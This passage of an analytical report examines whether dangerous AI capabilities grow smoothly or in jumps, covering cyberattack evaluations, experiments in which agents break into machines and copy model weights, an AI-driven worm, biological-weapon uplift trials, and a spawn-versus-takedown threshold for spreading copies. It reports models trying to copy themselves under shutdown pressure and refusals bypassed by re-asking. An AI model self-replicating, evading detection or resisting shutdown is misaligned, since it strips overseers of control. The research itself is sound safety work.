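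Avoiding detection is more plausibly a component that still holds models back. It hardly improved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, while almost everything else improved. None of AISI's published ranges has had defenders who watch and respond, so being bad at staying hidden doesn't lower a model's score on them. But it could make an attack fail against a company with alert security staff. If a later model improved sharply at this skill, attacks on defended networks could become feasible quite suddenly. Scores on the existing ranges would not reflect the improvement, because they are already at 100%.

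Based on these results, OpenAI also placed its models in a higher official risk category. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber ability "High", and it rates both Astra models one level higher, at "Critical". Under OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. AISI considers the Zero Energy results consistent with the Critical rating.

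Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in widely used products, but it did not succeed against fully hardened targets and solved none of the elite challenges. OpenAI reports that in expert-led assessments, GPT-6 Astra did get its own code to run in hardened browsers. The findings may differ because of how much the experts helped or because the companies define "hardened" differently. Either way, in September 2026 the model still could not break into some systems on its own.

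The NCSC, which advises British organisations on cyber defence, described the change as a jump in its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic standards. The NCSC does not regard the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It expects attacks by these models to be detectable, but detection helps only if someone reacts in time. It also told organisations that any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, and that they should install security updates on internet-connected systems within hours instead of days.

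That reading seems reasonable for a defender, because whether progress came as one jump or a very steep slope matters little to a company that reviews its risks once a year. The difference matters more to evaluators, who have to decide whether an unremarkable result from one model is a reason to worry less about the next. GPT-5.6 Sol's results would have been a poor guide to what followed. Thesis9 reports that AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and saw no sign that the acceleration was ending.

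### How the ability reaches attackers

AISI and Irregular tested models without the safeguards that ordinary users face, so a jump in their results doesn't immediately become a jump in what criminals can do. Access widens in steps that depend on developers' decisions as well as the models' ability.

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to participants in Project Glasswing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and, within days, to paying customers, but in a version that refuses advanced tasks such as writing exploits. It planned to give approved security professionals a less restricted version some weeks later, through a programme called Daybreak. It also applies stricter limits to accounts that it considers risky. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol,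 so the share of attempts that succeeded fell by a factor of nearly five. But a success rate of about one in twelve is still usable for someone who can try many times, unless the developer notices and closes the account.

Open-weight models have no such barrier. Anyone can run them privately, remove their safeguards and pass on copies, and the developer can't take them back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best of them were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on single tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the second comparison because it has fewer ranges than single tasks, but the result fits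 the pattern that long attacks are harder than their parts.

At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a model 4 to 7 months behind the frontier has a time horizon between about a third and a little over half as long as the frontier's. Lyptus found a similar delay of 5.7 months. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with either of the two Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again.

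A delay measured this way has two weaknesses as a forecast. First, it compares models on the day an open-weight model comes out, when the delay is shortest. If no better open-weight model appears for three months, a four-month delay becomes seven. Second, using it as a forecast assumes that open-weight developers can repeat every advance about as quickly as the last. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't show whether they can match the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they can't, the gap will widen for a while and may then close in one large step when somebody works out how to match them. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach an ability comparable to that of the Astra models during 2027.

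Actual attacks changed later than the test results. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late September 2026, software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates for months, but observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks. In November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers were combining freely available attack software with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. They exploited only known weaknesses, and their tools could do nothing that a typical attacker could not already do. The rise therefore probably reflects wider and cheaper use of fairly ordinary abilities, and not yet the kind of original research that AISI saw in Zero Energy.

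## Autonomous replication: one weak step holds back the whole

Autonomous replication is when an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other computers. It takes some of the skills that AISI's cyber ranges test, plus a lot of ordinary technical work, such as moving very large files and getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but if copies are running on other people's computers, someone has to find and disable every one.

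Most tests tell a model to replicate and measure whether it succeeds, so they don't show whether it would try without being told. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, but that in another study over half of the models tried to copy themselves when the service they were running came under pressure.

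### Four abilities and one average

AISI's 2025 benchmark, *RepliBench*, divides replication into four parts. A model has to obtain its own weights from where its developer keeps them, obtain money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and keep access to those machines while avoiding human control. AISI built 20 groups of simulated tasks, such as opening an account with a cloud provider, passing an identity check, and setting up copies that can copy themselves.

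The best of the seven models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 of the 20 task groups, or 9 of 20 when only the hardest version of each task counted. To pass, it needed a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This is a low bar, since a model that succeeds in only 6.7% of attempts reaches it ($1 - 0.933^{10} \approx 0.5$). If a model succeeded that rarely at each of the four parts and had one try at each, it would complete all four about once in 50,000 attempts. The real situation is somewhere between having ten tries at each part and having one, because a model can repeat a failed software installation, but a failed attempt to steal its own weights may alert the developer.

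RepliBench is better at ruling replication out than at confirming it. A model that fails some of the tasks probably can't replicate, but a model that passes each task separately might still fail to replicate. In 2025 the models tested were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling payments. They struggled to pass identity checks, get past realistic protections around weights, and set up copies that keep running.

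AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks 11 of the 20 groups over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. This average can rise a lot without bringing replication much closer, because failure at one step can stop the whole process. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but badly at installing themselves and persisting, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

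Other tests from 2025 also covered only part of the process. In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) gave eight models five simple tasks, such as copying a program to a neighbouring machine. The models passed in 26 of 40 cases, but none of the tasks involved acquiring money or computing power. Pan and colleagues got a small open-weight model to copy itself in 70% of attempts, but they gave it access to the new machine. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compared that result with RepliBench and found that the two support opposite conclusions. It concluded that the gap between completing the component tasks and replicating under realistic constraints "remains substantial".

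### Testing the sequence in one run

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published the experiment by Air and colleagues in May 2026. It tested whether an AI agent could break into a machine and copy a model onto it in a single run. The agent starts on one machine and learns the address of another, the target, which runs a web application with one deliberate flaw. It must find the flaw, take full control of the target, copy a model's weights and the accompanying software onto it, and start the copy. A run succeeds only if the copy answers a request.

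The targets were easy. Each had a single simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as intrusion detection, and stored login details where a real application rarely would. The targets also had suitable graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, and enough disk space for the weights, which took up about 119 gigabytes for the largest model.

Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights, so in this experiment they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The results show how well Claude and GPT models can install a model on a machine they have broken into, but a successful run produced a copy of a weaker model.

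The open-weight models did copy themselves. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of 47 runs (19%). The newer and much smaller Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one GPU costing $1 to $2 an hour to rent, succeeded in 16 of 48 (33%). In one demonstration, after a single instruction, it copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes.

Longer chains were much less reliable in the repeated tests. The researchers saved successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and used them to attack new targets. These copies succeeded 9% of the time, and the copies they made succeeded 6% of the time. If each copy had only one try, three replications in a row would happen about once in a thousand attempts.

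All these rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in a third of the rest, so its success rate over all runs was 15%.

### Where the Claude models failed

The rate of complete success rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 16% for Opus 4.5 that November and 81% for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The odds of success rose about threefold in the first six months and 21-fold in the next three. Air and colleagues recorded how far each run got, so we can see which steps were responsible for the improvement. In the table, each step's rate counts only runs that had completed the step before it.

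| Step | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take full control of the target | 36 of 36 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) | 35 of 36 (97%) |
| Find the model's files | 35 of 36 (97%) | 37 of 37 (100%) | 35 of 35 (100%) |
| Copy the weights to the target | 8 of 35 (23%) | 32 of 37 (86%) | 35 of 35 (100%) |
| Start the copy | 4 of 8 (50%) | 26 of 32 (81%) | 34 of 35 (97%) |
| Get an answer from the copy | 2 of 4 (50%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 29 of 34 (85%) |
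| Complete success | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 29 of 36 (81%) |

All three models broke in almost every time, so better hacking did not cause the improvement. Opus 4 mostly failed to copy the weights. Opus 4.5 usually managed that, but in most runs its copy started and never answered. For Opus 4.5, the steps after finding the files multiply to

$$0.865 \times 0.813 \times 0.231 \approx 0.16.$$

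If Opus 4.5 had been as good as Opus 4.6 at the last step and no better at anything else, the result would have been

$$0.865 \times 0.813 \times 0.853 \approx 0.60.$$

That one change would have raised complete success from 16% to 60%. If Opus 4.5 had instead matched Opus 4.6 at every step except the last, it would have reached only 22%. The last step accounts for between 44 and 59 points of the 64-percentage-point gap between the two models, depending on the order in which one adds the improvements.

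The samples are large enough to support this conclusion. The 95% intervals for the last step are about 11% to 42% for Opus 4.5 and 70% to 94% for Opus 4.6, so they don't overlap. But the samples are too small for some other comparisons in the table. The difference between 2 successes for Opus 4 and 6 for Opus 4.5 could easily be luck. So could the apparent decline at the last step, from 50% to 23%, because Opus 4 reached that step only four times. The intervals also cover only chance variation between runs of this test. The weak step might be different with another target or another model to copy.

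From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the success rate for copying the weights rose from 23% to 86%. But the runs that got past this step mostly failed at the end, so an evaluator who recorded only complete successes would have seen little change in November 2025. The full table showed that 70% of runs got as far as starting the copy. A model that fixed the last step could therefore succeed most of the time, although the table could not show when that would happen.

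### The same obstacle for OpenAI's models

OpenAI's models had trouble at almost the same point. GPT-5, from August 2025, copied the weights in 20 of 47 runs and never got the copy to start. GPT-5.1, from November, copied them in 22 of 85 runs and started the copy once, but that copy didn't answer. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, copied them in 29 of 36 runs and started the copy in 12, and all 12 copies answered.

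These figures combine starting a copy and getting an answer from it, since both are parts of the same job. With the weights in place, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy in 42 tries, while GPT-5.4 did in 41% of its tries. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 19% of its tries and Opus 4.6 in 83%. In both families, the main obstacle by late 2025 was getting a large model to run on a new machine.

For OpenAI's models, results on the separate steps gave almost no warning of the jump in complete success. The success rate was 0% for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, then 33% for the next model, and GPT-5.1 was no better than GPT-5 at taking control or copying the weights. Recording each step gives earlier warning only if models improve at some steps before others, or if the weak step itself improves gradually.

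The weak step did not improve gradually in the Claude models either. The odds of getting an answer from a copy once it had started rose about 19-fold in the three months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A bottleneck explains why this improvement had such a large effect on the total, but not why it was so fast. The step may itself be a chain of smaller ones, such as choosing settings, reading error messages and trying again, in which case modest gains at each would compound.

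Elicitation may matter too. Air and colleagues used general-purpose scaffolds without tuning them for the task. When the Qwen models handed the copying to a second agent, the later failures usually came from running out of working memory (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or from slow file transfers. A better scaffold might prevent many of these failures, so the rate of complete success could jump without a new model.

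### A test where breaking in was the hard part

The weakest step depends on the test as well as the model. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) that used an open-weight model small enough to run on one GPU. They tested it on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws, in 15 runs of seven days each. On average, it gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. Copies on machines without a GPU sent their model requests to infected machines that had one.

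Jack Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, gives success rates by stage for what appears to be the same experiment. The worm found flaws about 80% of the time, exploited them 53% of the time and then replicated 88% of the time, which multiplies to about 37%. Breaking in was the weakest stage and copying the strongest, the reverse of Palisade's results, partly because the researchers gave the worm ready-made tools for copying itself and its targets were more varied than Palisade's. When evaluators make some steps easier, whether for safety or convenience, they partly determine which step turns out to be the bottleneck.

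### What comes next in a real network

Palisade's experiment left out several things that real-world replication would require. The instructions named the target, so the agents did not have to find suitable machines. They did not have to pay for computing power or hide from anyone, and the copies did not have to survive for long. A closed model would also have to steal its own weights from its developer. Open-weight models don't have to do this, and some agents in the experiment downloaded the Qwen weights from the internet, without being told to, instead of copying them from the first machine.

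Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is finding machines that are reachable from the internet, have powerful GPUs and are protected poorly enough for current open-weight models to break in. Only a small share of servers meet all three conditions. But smaller models can run on many more machines, so if they become capable enough, they could get around this obstacle without being better hackers than current models.

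In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman report that a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. They are concerned about cheap connected devices, such as television boxes and smart ovens, which are numerous and often insecure. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence, but the tests omitted some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

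A 27-billion-parameter model did replicate in Palisade's experiment, but Palisade gave its agents a named target with a powerful GPU. A small device has much less room for a model and its software.

Avoiding detection is the other likely bottleneck. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Moving 119 gigabytes and starting a new AI service leaves traces, although companies that work with AI do both routinely. In Irregular's tests, models have hardly improved at staying hidden, so this step may hold back replication for some time after the others become easy.

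### When copies appear faster than they disappear

Persistence has a threshold of its own. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) states it as

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}},$$

where the two rates are how often a running copy produces a new one and how often defenders shut a copy down. This is the same condition as criticality in a chain reaction. Suppose each copy makes a new one every five days on average. If copies survive four days on average, each produces 0.8 new ones, and an outbreak that starts with one copy reaches about five in total before it dies out. If they survive six days, each produces 1.2, and the number of copies doubles about every three weeks until machines run out or defenders respond. A small improvement in staying hidden could therefore have a very large effect, even if the ability itself improved smoothly.

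A low success rate per attempt is not very reassuring. In Palisade's experiment, a replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues cite an industry report in which companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. In that time, a copy that made one attempt an hour and succeeded 6% of the time would produce about 14 new copies if it never ran out of easy targets. It almost certainly would run out, at least while it needs a powerful GPU. Copies that could run on small devices would have more targets but spread more slowly, and Zhou and Freeman expect their number to double over a period of days.

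Both rates depend partly on defenders. Companies can bring an outbreak back below the threshold without any change in the models, by installing security updates faster or looking for unexpected AI services on their machines. Tests of a model alone therefore can't show where the threshold is.

### Forecasts and what outsiders can observe

AISI judged in 2025 that models posed no immediate threat of autonomous replication but that this "could change rapidly". About a year later, models could complete the whole sequence against easy targets. The warning was reasonable, but it gave no date and would have fit much slower progress. AISI also predicted, more specifically, that models would soon do much better at identity checks because image generators had improved. Palisade's experiment did not test that prediction, because its agents took over machines instead of renting them.

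Earlier assessments of small models seem to have been too low. Guan and colleagues list several studies that had dismissed them as too weak for replication or serious hacking. They argue that small models already made decisions well enough and mainly lacked knowledge, which a scaffold can supply. Their worm supports this argument. A forecaster who looked only at the models' scores under a simple scaffold would have underestimated them.

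Zhou and Freeman's forecast is easier to check. They expect small models to match GLM-5.2's level in their tests by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their historical rate, and working small replicators to be possible soon afterwards. This assumes that success at the whole sequence will follow the general trend. Palisade's results give reason to doubt that, because success at the whole sequence can lag behind general ability while one step is weak, then catch up within a single release. Working small replicators could therefore arrive earlier or later than forecast.

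Outsiders can track progress on some of the remaining obstacles. Anyone can test open-weight models, and Palisade has published its code and records of its runs. For closed models, the public depends on what developers and institutes with special access choose to test and publish. Public evidence is likely to remain especially thin on staying hidden, which is one of the steps most likely to matter. Guan and colleagues sensibly chose not to improve their worm's concealment, because that would have made it more useful to criminals.

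### Company rules

Developers have given replication less weight in their own rules while models were getting better at it. Air and colleagues trace this change in two companies' policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections. The second version, in 2024, made it a "checkpoint", which did not require those safeguards, and the third version, in 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. In 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to move replication from the abilities that can delay a release to a category for research.

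Some evaluators still test autonomous replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added a scenario in which an automated process regularly shuts down running services to free up resources, and tested whether an agent copies itself elsewhere under that threat.

Rules on cyberoffense cover part of this danger, and they will matter more if breaking in proves to be the hardest step against real defences. But they would not have covered the change Palisade measured. Opus 4 could already break into the test machines every time, and over the next nine months the Claude models improved mainly at copying large files and getting a model to run. These are ordinary engineering skills that developers have strong commercial reasons to improve.

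## Help with biological weapons: test scores and laboratory results

Cyberattacks and replication happen on computers, so a model with the right tools can carry out every step itself. Making a biological weapon also takes physical laboratory work, which a language model can't do, but it could advise a person who does. *Uplift* is how much better people do a task with AI than with ordinary resources such as search engines. Researchers look for signs of it by testing what models know about biology and by running trials in which people do laboratory tasks with and without AI. In 2025 and 2026, these two methods gave very different results.

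### Scores above every expert

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped develop its 322 questions about solving problems in practical laboratory work. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no others. A random guess succeeds about once in 16 tries with four statements, and about once in 1,000 with ten.

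In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialties. In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that writes many of these tests, evaluated a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. The model scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before.

Open-weight models have reached similar scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, compares 13 of them on four of SecureBio's tests. The table gives the best result on each test.

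| Test | Human experts | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Best open-weight model, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 21.1% (text only) | 52.0% (with images) | 56.4% (text only) |
| Human pathogens | Below 31% | 64.7% | 61% |
| Molecular biology | Below 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% |
| Rare expert knowledge | Below 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the open-weight models took only the text questions of a revised virology test, and experts often answered only questions from their own fields. Refusals also make it hard to follow progress from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the pathogen questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered.

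These tests can no longer show that a model knows less than an expert, which was their main use in ruling out danger. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks. Epoch AI notes that even benchmarks designed to capture practical laboratory skills have saturated, and that it is unclear what this means for the real risk.

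Models do less well at deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a decision point and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that older tests rely on images selected for scientific papers, whereas daily laboratory work is full of failed experiments and ambiguous results.

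### Novices in a real laboratory

The largest trial so far ran from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete several tasks without human guidance. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind widely used in research. Earlier public studies of this kind were short or involved ten people or fewer.

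Only 4 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had expected 40% of the AI group and 19% of the group without it to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

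The AI group had better intermediate results. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the difference was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and it estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

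As with replication, success at one step, the cell task, had little effect on how many people finished, because the other two tasks were much harder. If everyone in the AI group had grown cells and the same proportion had then completed the rest, about 8% would have finished instead of 5%.

AI help made a much larger difference in a trial conducted entirely on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

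The two intervals don't quite overlap, but ratios from different tasks are hard to compare. In the cell task, 55% of people succeeded without AI, so even help that made everyone succeed would multiply the success rate by only about 1.8. Still, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital work than for physical work.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

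The obvious explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to do something.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offer a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. In November 2026, they and their colleagues published an analysis of the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. Before the hands-on part of the DNA task, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original trial counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began the hands-on part with choices that could work, and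 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the physical work was therefore about 41%, not the 21% that the original count implied.

Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If all of them had chosen correctly and 41% had then succeeded, roughly 25 people would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But it suggests that poor advice caused much of what looked like a physical bottleneck. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

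The way people used the models was partly to blame. In the computer-only trial, models working alone often did better than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a problem. But the people who used AI most did no better at the cell task than the rest of the group, so using it more is not enough on its own.

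### Skill, materials and time

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, which was also involved in the reanalysis, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people overrate tacit knowledge as a protection. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher. But over 90% of each group failed to complete all three core tasks in eight weeks, so skills that are easy to learn one at a time can still be hard to combine.

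The trial can't show how much of a barrier obtaining materials is, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and everything the tasks required. They also simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into one project. Success rates were therefore probably higher than they would be for a novice starting from nothing. But participants could work only four hours a day and had to stop after eight weeks, limits a determined person would not face.

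Better models can't fully remove the delays in physical work. An AI agent can retry a failed software installation within minutes, but living cells take days to grow. The AI group still finished the cell task about six days sooner on average, so good advice can prevent some failed attempts.

Automation could turn some manual steps into computer tasks. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models match or exceed experts at several computer-based laboratory tasks, and that code written by an OpenAI model, o4-mini, successfully ran a laboratory robot. The robot removes the need for manual skill at one step, but somebody still has to own, supply and maintain it. A remote laboratory that runs experiments for paying customers could take over more steps. The main obstacle would then be getting access to the laboratory rather than having the skill to do the work, because its staff could check who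 the customers are and refuse suspicious requests.

Better guidance could arrive fastest of these changes, because a new model reaches its users on the day it is released, while robots and laboratories spread only as fast as people buy and install them. Better guidance may also help some people more than the trial suggests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and judge the answers better.

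### Safeguards before proof

The companies had to act before this evidence was available. During 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with stronger safeguards against biological misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests. They did so because they could no longer rule out that their models could help a novice make a weapon, although none of them had shown this. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a month before the laboratory trial began and nine months before its results came out.

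A post for METR (2026) by one of the trial's senior authors explains that companies could treat biology test scores as a sign of safety as long as models scored below experts. Once models scored above the experts, the tests could neither confirm the danger nor rule it out. Investigating the danger properly took a trial that cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year. Four new frontier models came out while participants were still in the laboratory.

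Gradual progress makes this problem worse, because a trial can detect a large jump much more easily than a small rise. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without AI. For an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 25%, a trial needs about 50 people in each group; for an increase to 10%, it needs about 430. If uplift grows slowly, several generations of models could pass before a trial of ordinary size found a significant effect. Researchers also have not agreed on how much uplift is too much. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a fivefold increase as an example of an effect that trials should be designed to detect, and proposes using benchmark scores to predict uplift between trials.

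In hindsight, the safeguards probably came before novices could gain much from the models. The interval in the laboratory trial excludes a fivefold increase, at least for those participants and models. Acting early also hinders legitimate research. Opus 4 refused more than half of SecureBio's molecular biology questions, which cover methods that any laboratory in the field needs. But filters take months to build, and METR's post argues that early use gives developers time to make them more accurate. That seems better than starting to build them after a trial has found a serious problem.

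### What experts expected

Experts had treated high virology scores as a warning sign. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained certain abilities, one of which was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Matching a top team is harder than beating individual virologists, which o3 did in most cases in early 2025 and GPT-5.5 did in every case a year later.

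Scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. For the laboratory trial, forecasters made the opposite mistake. Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict its results before they were known:

| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with a strong record | 8% | 16% |
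| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The figures for each group are medians. Virologists were the furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but only 17 virologists responded. After seeing the results, most respondents lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak or left it unchanged.

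The forecasters also lowered their forecasts for future trials. The median respondent expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated with newer models in 2026, and 11% in 2030. But these forecasts predate the finding that many participants did the hands-on work with the wrong materials or method, partly because models had given them bad advice. If better advice doubled the number who completed the DNA task, as in the rough calculation above, and the same share of them completed the other core tasks, about 11% would complete all three. A single generation of better models could then produce the improvement that forecasters expected to take until 2030.

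## Which structural features separate the smooth cases from the lumpy ones

The table compares the eight cases on nine features that might explain why progress was smooth or lumpy. Several entries are judgement calls. In the AI cases, a unit is a trained model.

| Feature | Solar panels | Nuclear plants | Nuclear weapons | Language-model skills | Reasoning models | Cyberoffense | Autonomous replication | Help with biological weapons |
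|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Smooth | Costs stalled or rose | One enormous jump | Smooth average, sudden skills | Small jump, then faster trend | Fast, with jumps worth months | Sudden rise in complete runs | Fast in tests, no clear gain in the laboratory |
| One main bottleneck | Only briefly (silicon) | No | Yes, fissile material | For some skills | No sign of one | Perhaps staying hidden | Yes, running the copied model | Yes, the hardest tasks |
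| Units | Billions, small | Hundreds, huge | Few, costly | Few, large | Few, large | Few, large | Few, large | Few, large |
| All steps must succeed | No | No | Yes | For exact answers | No, the index is an average | In whole attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Physical threshold | No | No | Critical mass | No | No | No | No, but spread has a similar one | No |
| Change of method | Gradual | New designs | New energy source | No | Reinforcement learning | Perhaps original research | None known | None known |
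| Time between versions | Days to months | Years | No earlier version | Months | Months | Months | Months | Months |
| People and money | Many | Many | Very many, very suddenly | Many | Many | Many | Few on this ability | Few on this ability |
| Measure | Graded | Graded | Graded | Both kinds | Graded | Both kinds | Both kinds | Both kinds |
| Steps outside the technology | Few | Regulation, site work | Few | None | None | Defenders, access to models | Machines, defenders | Laboratory, materials |

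### Features that match the pattern

The feature that best separates the smooth cases from the lumpy ones is whether every step has to succeed. Solar costs, nuclear construction costs and Epoch AI's capability index all add up or average many parts, and none of them shows a large jump. The bomb, exact arithmetic, whole cyberattacks and replication all require everything to work at once, and each went from failure to success quickly. The task in the biology trial also requires every step to succeed, and the rate of complete success is still near zero.

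Having a single bottleneck matches the split between smooth and lumpy cases almost as well as having a chain of steps, but the two features are hard to separate because any chain has a weakest step. Arithmetic gives some evidence that progress on a chain can look sudden without a bottleneck. All the digits of a long sum are about equally hard, so there is no obvious bottleneck, yet the scores for complete answers still jumped. In the reverse case, where one hard-to-improve component dominates the cost, the model by McNerney and colleagues predicts that costs fall in steps, but none of the eight cases tests that properly.

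Longer gaps between versions make existing progress look lumpier. If time horizons on cyber tasks doubled smoothly every 4.7 months, which is AISI's figure, models released three months apart would still differ by a factor of 1.6. Long gaps do not create progress, though. Nuclear plants, for example, had years between designs and got more expensive.

### Features that do not match, or cannot be separated

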